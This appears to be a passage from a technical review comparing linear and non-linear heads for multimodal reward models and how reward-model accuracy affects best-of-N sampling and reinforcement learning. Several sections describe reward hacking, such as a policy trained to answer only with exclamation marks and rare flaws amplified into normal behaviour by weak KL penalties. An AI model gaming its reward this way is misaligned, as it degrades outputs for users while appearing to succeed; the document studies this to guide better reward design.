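| MR²Bench-Image | 240 | 52.5 | 51.2 | 47.1 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 47.1 |
| VideoRewardBench | 1,563 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 65.7 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 54.9 |
| MR²Bench-Video | 495 | 47.1 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| Average | | 64.8 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 60.5 |

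SiLU has the highest average, and Yang and colleagues write that BaseReward found the same. However, SiLU's lead over the linear head is much larger in BaseReward than in their study. On VL-RewardBench, averaged over the three categories, the lead is 5.3 points in BaseReward and 0.1 in theirs. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, it is 10 pairs in BaseReward and one pair in theirs.

Most of the 0.8-point lead in the average comes from the two MR²Bench benchmarks, where SiLU gets 3 more image questions and about 9 more video questions right. Each benchmark has the same weight in the average, so a few questions on a small benchmark can move it noticeably. The lead is smaller than the standard error of the difference between the two heads' averages, which would be about 1.2 points if their errors were independent.

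SiLU scored highest of the five MLP heads, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. Even if all five heads were equally good, sampling error could put the highest average up to about 1 point above the mean of the five. ReLU did no better than the linear head, and the four MLP heads other than Tanh averaged 63.9, almost the same as the linear head's 64.0. This experiment therefore gives no good evidence that a hidden layer helps.

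The tanh head's scores differ sharply from those of the other heads. In BaseReward it scored 3.6 points above the linear head on VL-RewardBench. Here it averages 3.5 points below the linear head, although it has the best score on VL-RewardBench by a wide margin. The low average comes mainly from MM-RLHF-RewardBench, where it gets 25 fewer pairs right than the linear head, and from VideoRewardBench, where it is only 5 points better than guessing. These losses are too large to be explained by sampling error. Tanh's gradient nearly vanishes for large inputs, which may have hindered training, but with only one run it is impossible to tell whether the activation function or random variation in training caused the losses.

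### Why SiLU's lead differs between the studies

One difference is how far the backbone can adapt. LoRA restricts changes to the backbone, which should make a hidden layer in the head more useful. If that mattered here, the MLP head should have gained more on Molmo2 than in a study with full fine-tuning, but it gained less. LoRA is an unlikely explanation, unless Zhang and colleagues also used it.

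Joint scoring is a more likely explanation. On Molmo2, the attention layers can compare a response with the earlier ones before the head computes anything. This adds non-linear computation to the backbone and may leave less for a hidden layer in the head to do. Yang and colleagues also trained a model that scores each response separately, so they could test this explanation by training that version once with a linear head and once with a SiLU head.

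The loss probably matters little, because it differs from the Bradley–Terry loss only for samples with more than two responses, which make up about 35% of Yang and colleagues' full dataset.

The learning rate could matter a great deal. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If Zhang and colleagues used the settings of their final run for the ablation too, the learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁶ and the batch size was 128. One pass over 200,000 pairs would then take about 1,560 steps, and each weight in the head could move by at most about 0.005. A common default is to draw the starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a new linear head would stay close to its random starting point and most of the adaptation would have to happen in the backbone.

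In Yang and colleagues' ablation, the learning rate falls steadily from 10⁻⁴ to zero over about 3,420 steps (three epochs in batches of 64), so a weight in the head could move by about 0.17, more than thirty times as far. Their linear head had a much better chance to learn, which might explain why it did about as well as the MLP heads. In a two-layer head, small changes to thousands of weights add up, so a low learning rate limits it less. This could also explain why the two-layer head without an activation function scored 2.9 points above the linear head on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. A simple test would be to give the linear head a higher learning rate than the backbone.

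Chance may account for the rest. SiLU's lead on VL-RewardBench differs by 5.2 points between the studies, which is about twice the standard error from the choice of pairs, and variation between training runs adds to that error. The backbones, the training data and possibly the widths of the heads also differ, so two experiments aren't enough to separate these causes.

### MLP and transformer heads for grading questions

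A head can also be more elaborate than an MLP. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to grade questions that a reviewer might ask about a research paper. Human experts gave 572 pairs of a question and a paper yes-or-no labels on three criteria: whether the question takes effort to answer, cites evidence from the paper and is grounded in the paper's content. The model is trained directly on these labels instead of on preference pairs, and its reward is the number of criteria it predicts the question meets, from 0 to 3.

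The backbone is gpt-oss-20b, a language model with about 20 billion parameters, and each criterion has its own head. Pooling combines the hidden states of the last 50 or 128 tokens into one vector of 2,880 numbers. The transformer head splits this vector into segments and treats them as a short sequence. Attention layers exchange information between the segments, another attention step combines them into one vector, and a small MLP refines the result. Both kinds of head are non-linear functions of the backbone's output. The table gives the average accuracy over the three criteria.

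| Backbone | Pooling | MLP head | Transformer head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | none | 62 | 69 |
| Frozen | 50 tokens | 65 | 72 |
| Frozen | 128 tokens | – | 71 |
| Trained | none | 63 | 70 |
| Trained | 50 tokens | 67 | 73 |
| Trained | 128 tokens | 66 | 72 |

The transformer head scores 6 or 7 points higher in every direct comparison. Training the backbone adds only 1 or 2 points, so Sharma and colleagues kept it frozen in their final model, which trains in 30 minutes on one GPU. With so few labels, the backbone probably has little to learn from, and the form of the head matters more.

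The size of the lead is uncertain because the accuracy on each criterion would have a standard error of about 2 points even if the test used all 572 pairs, and about 4 points if it used a fifth of them. The five settings also share the same small set of labels, so the consistent lead across them is less convincing than it looks.

The accuracies are also hard to interpret. In the human evaluation that Sharma and colleagues report, most of the questions written by language models failed each criterion. If the test data contained equal numbers of questions from people and from the three baseline models, with the same pass rates as in that evaluation, always predicting "no" would be right about 75% of the time, which is more than either head achieves. They also report that the final model agrees with the experts more than 70% of the time on both positive and negative labels, which a constant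 answer could not do. Reporting the average of these two agreement rates for each head would make the heads easier to compare.

The experiment has no linear head, so it does not show whether non-linearity helps on this backbone. For ordinary preference pairs on frozen text embeddings, the best available figure is still Kirin's, where a small network beat a linear probe by 2.3 points.

### Three head designs for helpfulness and safety

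*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to combine helpfulness and safety in a reward model for images and text. GPT-4o rated each response from −2 to 2 on helpfulness and harmlessness, and weighted the two ratings according to the question. A harmless question might get a weight of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a request for something dangerous the reverse. The target score is the weighted sum of the two ratings, with the weights adjusted for disagreement between repeated ratings. All three designs use Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the backbone.

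- The single design has one MLP head on the hidden state, which predicts the weighted score.
- The sequential design first trains one head for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. It then freezes them and passes their scores to a small MLP, which predicts the weighted score.
- The parallel design trains heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score together, all on the hidden state.

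| Design | Accuracy, target scores at least 2 apart | Accuracy, target scores at least 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 79.1 ± 0.8 | 81.4 ± 0.6 |
| Sequential | 85.5 ± 0.7 | 86.8 ± 0.5 |
| Parallel | 96.3 ± 0.4 | 98.7 ± 0.3 |

The differences are far larger than the reported spreads, but they can't be attributed to the shape of the head alone, because the sequential and parallel designs learn from separate ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, while the single design gets only the combined score. The extra labels alone could explain much of the 17-point gap between the single and parallel designs. When a policy uses it, the parallel design is equivalent to one head trained on the hidden state to predict the weighted score, with the two ratings as additional targets only during training.

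The sequential design also has a structural weakness because its final MLP receives only the two scores, not the question. Adding hidden layers to the MLP can't fix this, which is the same problem that fixed weights have in the ArmoRM example. The parallel design avoids it because its weighted-score head takes the hidden state as input, which includes information about the question.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem that the parallel design has a lower error than the other two. To compare it with the single design, the proof adds up the Fisher information from all the labels that each design uses. The parallel design has more information because it uses more labels, so the argument would apply equally to linear heads. The proof also requires the information from the extra labels to cover every direction in the parameter space. The dataset has about 123,000 rated responses with two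 ratings each, so the extra labels can cover at most about 246,000 directions, far fewer than a backbone with 7 billion parameters has.

None of the three designs has a linear head, and GPT-4o generated the labels for both training and testing. The results support collecting separate ratings for qualities that people weigh differently depending on the question, which a developer could do while still using linear heads.

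### Larger effects from data, backbone and joint scoring

The two studies that compared SiLU with a linear head in ablations also varied other parts of the reward model, so the head's effect can be compared with the effects of those changes. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results on VL-RewardBench and Yang and colleagues' averages over their six benchmarks.

| Study | Change | Gain in points |
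|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | linear head to two layers with SiLU | 5.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | InternVL2-8B to Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters to 7 billion | 8.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 200,000 pairs to 2.8 million, with a learning-rate search | 5.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | one reward model to the average of two | 3.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | linear head to two layers with SiLU | 0.8 |
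| Yang and colleagues | loss on the full ranking to loss on the best response | 1.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 73,000 samples to 436,000 | 6.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | separate to joint scoring, Molmo2-4B | 10.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | separate to joint scoring, Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.1 |

If the 5.3-point gain is real, adding a hidden layer helps about as much as using fourteen times the training data, and it takes almost no extra compute per run. If the true gain is closer to 0.8 points, nearly every other change in the table has a larger effect.

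The source of the data can matter more than its amount. When Zhang and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time, accuracy on MM-RLHF-RewardBench ranged from 61.8% to 89.4%. The best result came from their default 200,000 pairs, which include data from the MM-RLHF project. MMPR, a dataset ten times as large, reached 64.1%, though it did better than the default data on VL-RewardBench. Training on preference data that resembles a benchmark can therefore raise the score on it by far more than any of the seven heads did.

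Some of the paper's figures for individual datasets are unreliable. For Tulu-3, a text-only preference dataset, the paper gives a VL-RewardBench score of 55.1 in its overview and 61.9 in its breakdown by category. This gap is larger than the difference between the linear and SiLU heads.

The best choice of backbone also depends on the task. InternVL3-8B scored 5.0 points below Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VL-RewardBench but 8.2 points above it on the text-only RewardBench. A larger backbone helped less consistently. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on VL-RewardBench by 3.0 points but lowered its score on MM-RLHF-RewardBench by 0.6 points, a difference of one pair.

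Yang and colleagues saw their largest gain with joint scoring on Molmo2-4B, where the average rose from 54.0 to 64.8. In this comparison they also changed the loss, from Bradley–Terry to cross-entropy over all the responses.

| Benchmark | Molmo2-4B, separate | Molmo2-4B, joint | Qwen3-VL-4B, separate | Qwen3-VL-4B, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 57.7 | 62.1 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 61.9 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.2 |
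| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 64.7 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 84.7 |
| MR²Bench-Image | 41.2 | 52.5 | 49.6 | 58.8 |
| VideoRewardBench | 60.8 | 64.3 | 58.1 | 64.9 |
| MR²Bench-Video | 37.6 | 47.1 | 40.6 | 47.5 |
| Average | 54.0 | 64.8 | 63.0 | 65.1 |

With Qwen3-VL-4B as the backbone, separate scoring beats joint scoring by 2.3 to 4.1 points on all three pairwise image benchmarks. Joint scoring is better on the two video benchmarks and on both benchmarks with four responses. Comparing candidates directly seems to help most when there are several of them, which is the case joint scoring was designed for.

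The 10.8-point gain on Molmo2 may partly reflect a poor run with separate scoring. In that run, Molmo2 got only 110 of the 170 pairs in MM-RLHF-RewardBench right, while Qwen3-VL-4B got 151 with the same method and a backbone of similar size. Repeating the runs, or tuning the learning rate separately for each method, would show how much of the gain comes from joint scoring. The 2.1-point gain on Qwen3-VL-4B is more than twice SiLU's lead over the linear head on Molmo2, but it is a difference between single runs and could also be due to chance.

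## What accuracy gains bring to policy training

In best-of-2 sampling, a reward model keeps the better output exactly as often as it ranks such pairs correctly, so higher accuracy directly improves the outputs. Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2% to 76.5% by replacing a linear head with two layers and a SiLU. If a policy's outputs resembled the benchmark's pairs, the hidden layer would lead to about 5 more correct choices in 100. The 0.8-point gain that Yang and colleagues measured would lead to fewer than 1 more in 100.

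Reinforcement learning not only chooses between outputs but also changes the policy. The policy then produces outputs unlike those in the preference pairs, and the size of the reward model's errors starts to matter as well as their number.

### Best-of-N with more samples

For larger N, the benefit of higher accuracy depends on how scores and true quality are related. Suppose both follow a normal distribution over the policy's outputs, with correlation ρ. Then

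pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

average quality of the selected output = ρ · m_N

Here m_N is the average value of the largest of N standard normal draws, about 0.56 for N = 2 and 1.77 for N = 16. Quality is measured in standard deviations above the policy's average output.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation ρ | Quality, best of 2 | Quality, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.2% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.09 |
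| 76.5% | 0.74 | 0.42 | 1.31 |

The more accurate reward model improves the selected output by 20% more at any N. The less accurate one would need about 36 samples to match what the more accurate one achieves with 16. By this calculation, the gain of 5.3 points is worthwhile because it reduces sampling by more than half. But the calculation holds only if the correlation is just as strong among the highest-scoring outputs. It is most likely to fail for these outputs, because a very high score can come from either a very good output or a large error in the reward model.

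### When the more accurate reward model trains a worse policy

Under the penalised objective, a score difference of Δ multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(Δ/β). Suppose there are ten prompts, each with one better and one worse answer that the policy initially gives equally often, and β = 1. Two reward models score these answers:

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 9, by 0.1 each | 8, by 1 each |
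| Pairs ranked wrongly | 1, by 5 | 2, by 0.5 each |
| Pairwise accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Better answer with best-of-2 | 70% | 65% |
| Better answer after reinforcement learning | 47% | 66% |

Model A is better for best-of-2, which uses only the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, each of its nine correct rankings raises the better answer's probability only to 52.5%, while its one large mistake lowers that probability to 0.7%, so the policy ends up slightly worse than before training. With β = 0.01, the policy trained on A would give the better answer 90% of the time, but a penalty this weak causes other problems when the policy can write more than two answers.

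Bewley and colleagues' reward trees were more accurate than a neural network on two aircraft tasks but led to worse agents.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Model A also teaches slowly. If the policy gives the better of two answers with probability p, the gradient of the average reward with respect to that answer's logit (the number the policy turns into a probability) is

p · (1 − p) · Δ

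At p = 0.5, the gradient is 0.025 for a score difference of 0.1 and 0.25 for a difference of 1. With many possible outputs, the gradient for each output's logit is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. If the outputs the policy writes all have nearly the same reward, every gradient is close to zero. A reward model can therefore rank all pairs correctly but give rewards that vary so little that the policy barely improves. The variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model may suit one starting policy better than another.

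Multiplying all scores by 10 would increase the variance without changing the accuracy, but it would also raise A's error from 5 to 50. The useful score differences need to be large relative to the misleading ones, which pairwise accuracy does not measure.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which both Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used, reduces the effect of scale. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses. The usual version of the algorithm then computes

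advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO computes a response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 1 give advantages of 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, and so do rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0.01. In a group of two with different rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so only the order matters, as in pairwise accuracy.

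However, GRPO also magnifies small errors in the reward scores. If four responses are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, the update is as large as when one response is clearly the best. A reward model for GRPO therefore needs to be accurate on the policy's own outputs, which are often very similar.

A linear head and an MLP head can end training with different score scales, even on the same data, and this affects how to compare them. If the algorithm does not normalise rewards, using the same β for both effectively applies a different penalty to each. GRPO's normalisation removes this difference.

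### Errors on outputs that the pairs don't cover

Suppose one output in 1,000 has an odd property that leads the reward model to mistakenly score it 10, while all other outputs score 0. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an output, so the flaw hardly affects pairwise accuracy. The table shows how often the user sees such an output.

| Use of the reward model | Share of outputs with the flaw |
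|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Best-of-2 | 0.2% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 5 | 0.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 2 | 13% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 96% |

Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as before, so best-of-2 can at most double how often a flaw appears. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and a moderate change in β is enough to turn a rare flaw into the policy's normal behaviour. The reward then keeps rising while the outputs get worse, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. Ibarz and colleagues saw this in Atari games when they froze their reward models and trained new agents on them.

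A reward model with good overall accuracy can still do badly on a whole category of prompts. Zhang and colleagues' reward model, trained on their default 200,000 pairs, averaged 75.6% on VL-RewardBench. But it chose the right response for only 38% to 43% of the safety and bias pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, depending on the table in the paper. This is worse than guessing, so a policy trained on this reward model would probably get worse on such prompts. The final BaseReward model, whose training data included text-only preferences, reached 81.5% on the same category.

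### Policies trained with BaseReward

Zhang and colleagues used BaseReward, which has a SiLU layer between the last hidden state and the score, to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO. The prompts tested perception, chart reading and reasoning, and all had known correct answers. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight responses. The researchers compared four rewards:

- BaseReward's score;
- an exact-match reward, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise;
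- a hybrid, which is 1 for an exact match and σ(r) otherwise, where r is BaseReward's score;
- the judgements of R1-Reward, a model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses between two responses.

WildVision and LLaVA-Wild test open-ended conversation about images, and MathVista tests mathematics. The last column averages all nine scores that the paper reports.

| Reward | WildVision | LLaVA-Wild | MathVista | Average of nine |
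|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.4 | 82.3 | 61.8 | 58.3 |
| Exact match | 46.4 | 80.3 | 63.1 | 58.5 |
| R1-Reward | 51.4 | 82.7 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| BaseReward | 54.0 | 84.0 | 60.9 | 60.0 |
| Hybrid | 54.0 | 85.0 | 64.3 | 61.0 |

BaseReward improved conversation but slightly lowered the mathematics score, while exact match did the opposite. This is probably because a learned reward model can score a well-presented wrong solution above a clumsy correct one, and exact match cannot. The hybrid had the best or joint best result on eight of the nine scores.

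The comparison with R1-Reward shows that benchmark accuracy and policy quality can be only loosely connected. The BaseReward model in these runs is more accurate than R1-Reward by 10 points on VL-RewardBench and 11 points on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, but less accurate by 9 points on Multimodal RewardBench. The policy trained with BaseReward scores 0.8 points higher on average than the one trained with R1-Reward. Zhang and colleagues write that BaseReward was superior on all the policy benchmarks, but in their results R1-Reward was ahead by 0.1 points on MMBench, a general test, and by 0.3 points on MathVista.

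BaseReward's practical advantage is larger. It scores each of the eight responses once, whereas R1-Reward writes a judgement for each of the 56 ordered pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that waiting for these judgements took up much of the training time.

The runs did not include a policy trained with a linear-head version of BaseReward. They therefore show that a reward model with a hidden layer can improve a policy, but not whether the hidden layer contributed to the improvement.

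### The zero point of the hybrid reward

The hybrid reward has a weakness with both linear and MLP heads, because σ(r) depends heavily on where zero lies and the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine this. If a wrong answer scores 0, its hybrid reward is 0.5. Adding 4 to every score changes none of the rankings, but it raises that answer's hybrid reward to 0.98, almost as much as a correct answer gets.

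Real reward models can give scores far from zero. Zhilin Wang and colleagues report that Nemotron 70B's scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and that a response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one. The hybrid formula would turn that score into 0.0000003, so a mediocre wrong answer and a terrible one would earn practically the same reward.

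A penalty during training can keep scores centred on zero, but Zhang and colleagues left it out because they found the penalty reduced accuracy. A developer using the hybrid can instead subtract the average score of a sample of responses before applying σ. This doesn't change any rankings, but it also doesn't correct for differences between prompts, which the loss leaves undetermined too.

### Joint and separate scoring in GRPO

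Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train Molmo2-4B on open-ended prompts about images and videos, with four responses per prompt. Their reward model scores the four responses jointly, with a SiLU layer between each response's last hidden state and its score. For comparison, they trained policies with a reward model that scores each response separately.

| Policy | WildVision | LLaVA-Wild | MMHal (0 to 6) |
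|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6 | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| Joint scoring | 60.2 | 97.0 | 4.25 |
| Separate scoring, best run | 55.8 | 91.6 | 4.17 |

MMHal measures hallucinations, and a higher score means fewer of them. Joint scoring raised the WildVision win rate by 5.6 points, and separate scoring raised it by 1.2. If WildVision had 500 questions, a win rate near 55% would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 judged all three tests.

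The separate-scoring result is the best of four attempts. The settings differed from those of the joint-scoring run:

| Scoring | Weights trained | Learning rate | KL coefficient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | all except the image encoder | 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | WildVision 60.2 |
| Separate | LoRA, rank 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | WildVision 55.8 |
| Separate | LoRA, rank 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | only exclamation marks |
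| Separate | full fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | hallucination rate up from 39.6% to 52.1% |
| Separate | full fine-tuning | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | WildVision 53.4 |

The policy that answered every question with exclamation marks is a clear case of reward hacking. Few if any preference pairs contain such answers, so a reward model can be right on most benchmark pairs and still give these answers a high score.

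Yang and colleagues conclude that joint scoring avoids this instability because it compares the responses directly. Their runs don't establish this, because no separate-scoring run used the same settings as the joint run. Three had a KL penalty less than half as strong, which makes reward hacking more likely. The fourth had a KL penalty ten times as strong and a tenth of the learning rate, which limits how much the policy can learn. The separate-scoring reward model was probably also much less accurate, as it was when Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on the same backbone. Repeating the separate-scoring run with full fine-tuning, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a KL coefficient of 0.05 would remove the difference in settings.

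Their explanation is also incomplete, because GRPO also turns separate scores into comparisons by subtracting the group's average reward. Joint scoring makes the comparison earlier, in the backbone's non-linear layers, which can help the model detect differences between two similar responses.

Neither result is evidence about the head, because the experiment compares scoring schemes.

### One linear head, two algorithms

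The runs by Zhilin Wang and colleagues from October 2024 no longer have the top scores, but they separate the effect of the reward model from that of the algorithm. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with the reward model Nemotron 70B, whose linear head leaves all the non-linearity in the backbone. They trained one policy with PPO and another with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. They also ran PPO with an older NVIDIA reward model.

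The main test, Arena Hard, has 500 difficult user questions. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a similar test that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Policy | Reward model's RewardBench score | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 55.7 | 38.1 | 1,729 |
| PPO, older reward model | 88.8 | 49.3 | 38.2 | 1,506 |
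| PPO, Nemotron 70B | 94.1 | 58.6 | 43.8 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE, Nemotron 70B | 94.1 | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 |

With PPO, the policy trained with the more accurate reward model scored 9.3 points higher on Arena Hard than the policy trained with the older one. The higher accuracy may have helped, but the older reward model also had different training data and an older Llama backbone, and its policy had one round of PPO instead of two. A reward model with nearly 89% accuracy on RewardBench still produced a policy that did worse on Arena Hard than the starting model.

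Changing the algorithm made a much larger difference. With the same reward model, REINFORCE scored 26.4 points higher than PPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, and errors in those predictions distort the updates. This version of REINFORCE instead samples four responses to each prompt from the policy and compares each response's reward with the average of the other three. Zhilin Wang and colleagues think this difference explains why REINFORCE reached much higher rewards.

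Some of the gain on Arena Hard may come from longer answers. In the table, the score rises with average answer length, and the REINFORCE policy's answers are 27% longer than the starting model's. But the policy also gained 19.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length, so longer answers probably don't explain the whole gain. Its scores on general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within a point of the starting model's, and its coding score rose by 3 points, so it achieved the higher reward without losing these skills.

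### Correlation across ten reward models

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically whether better reward models train better policies. They trained ten reward models with linear heads on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, using two Llama backbones (3 and 8 billion parameters). They then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, keeping the policy's training data and settings fixed.

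They evaluated the reward models with probes instead of pairwise accuracy. For each of six attributes, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity, they froze the reward model and trained a linear classifier, the probe, to predict the attribute's label from the model's last hidden state. The probe's accuracy shows how much information about that attribute the hidden state contains in linear form. For every attribute, probe accuracy correlated with the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy at above 0.8.

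With only ten reward models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. The ten are not independent, since they differ only in backbone and amount of data. A larger backbone and more data probably improve both the probes and the policy, so the study supports the general claim that much better reward models train better policies, but it can't show whether a one-point difference between two heads would matter. The relation may reverse for the strongest reward models, as *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found with scores on the original RewardBench. According to Yang and colleagues, RewardBench 2 correlates better with downstream use.

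Linear probes could also underrate a reward model with an MLP head, because training can leave information in the hidden state that the head's hidden layer can extract but a linear classifier would miss. This is an inference, because all ten reward models had linear heads.

### Ignoring rewards far from familiar outputs

In a second experiment, Chenglong Wang and colleagues improved a policy without changing the reward model's accuracy. They clustered hidden states for each of the six qualities and computed the cluster centres. During PPO, they measured the distance from each new response's hidden state to the nearest centre. They left a response out of the update if this distance was more than 140, assuming that the response was unfamiliar to the reward model.

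The policy trained this way won 62.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against about 57% for ordinary PPO. Dropping the same number of responses at random gave 54.3%, so the gain came from choosing which responses to drop, not from training on fewer. These win rates come from a single seed, so their exact values are uncertain.

A linear head computes the score r = u · h, so moving the hidden state h a distance D in the direction of u raises the score by |u| · D, even if no training pair was nearby. The policy can keep increasing its reward this way as long as it can find text that moves h further in that direction. Limiting the distance therefore also limits the reward the policy can gain this way.

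### What a hidden layer might change

None of these policy runs changes only the head, so the effect of a hidden layer on the policy remains a matter of inference.

The activation function determines how the score behaves far from the training data. With ReLU or SiLU, the score can keep rising as the hidden state moves away, just as with a linear head. With Tanh, the hidden units' outputs are bounded, so no two scores can differ by more than twice the sum of the output weights' absolute values. This limits how strongly the policy can favour any output, but the limit is of little use if the weights are large. Yang and colleagues' Tanh head also had the lowest average accuracy of the six they tested, so the lower accuracy might outweigh the benefit of bounded scores.

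A hidden layer could also change how many prompts a single exploit works on. A linear head rewards the same direction for every prompt, so one exploit may raise the score on all of them, whereas with an MLP head it might work on only some. But a reward model with an MLP head can be wrong in more directions, and the extra flexibility makes it easier to fit mislabelled pairs. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and the difference between heads may be small because the backbone is highly non-linear in the text with either one.

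Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues have already trained reward models that share a backbone and data but differ in their heads, which is most of what a direct test needs. The test could start with best-of-N, using the linear and SiLU versions to select from the same stored outputs, which requires no policy training. The next step would be to run GRPO with each version, using the same settings and several seeds, and have people compare the resulting policies. Scoring the policies with either reward model would be circular, because each policy was trained to increase its score from one of them.

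Training a policy takes much more compute than training a reward model. Zhilin Wang and colleagues list 8 node-hours for training a Bradley–Terry reward model and 64 for training a policy with REINFORCE, on nodes with eight GPUs each. If these figures are for single runs, comparing two reward-model heads with three seeds each would take 48 node-hours for the reward models and 384 for the policies.
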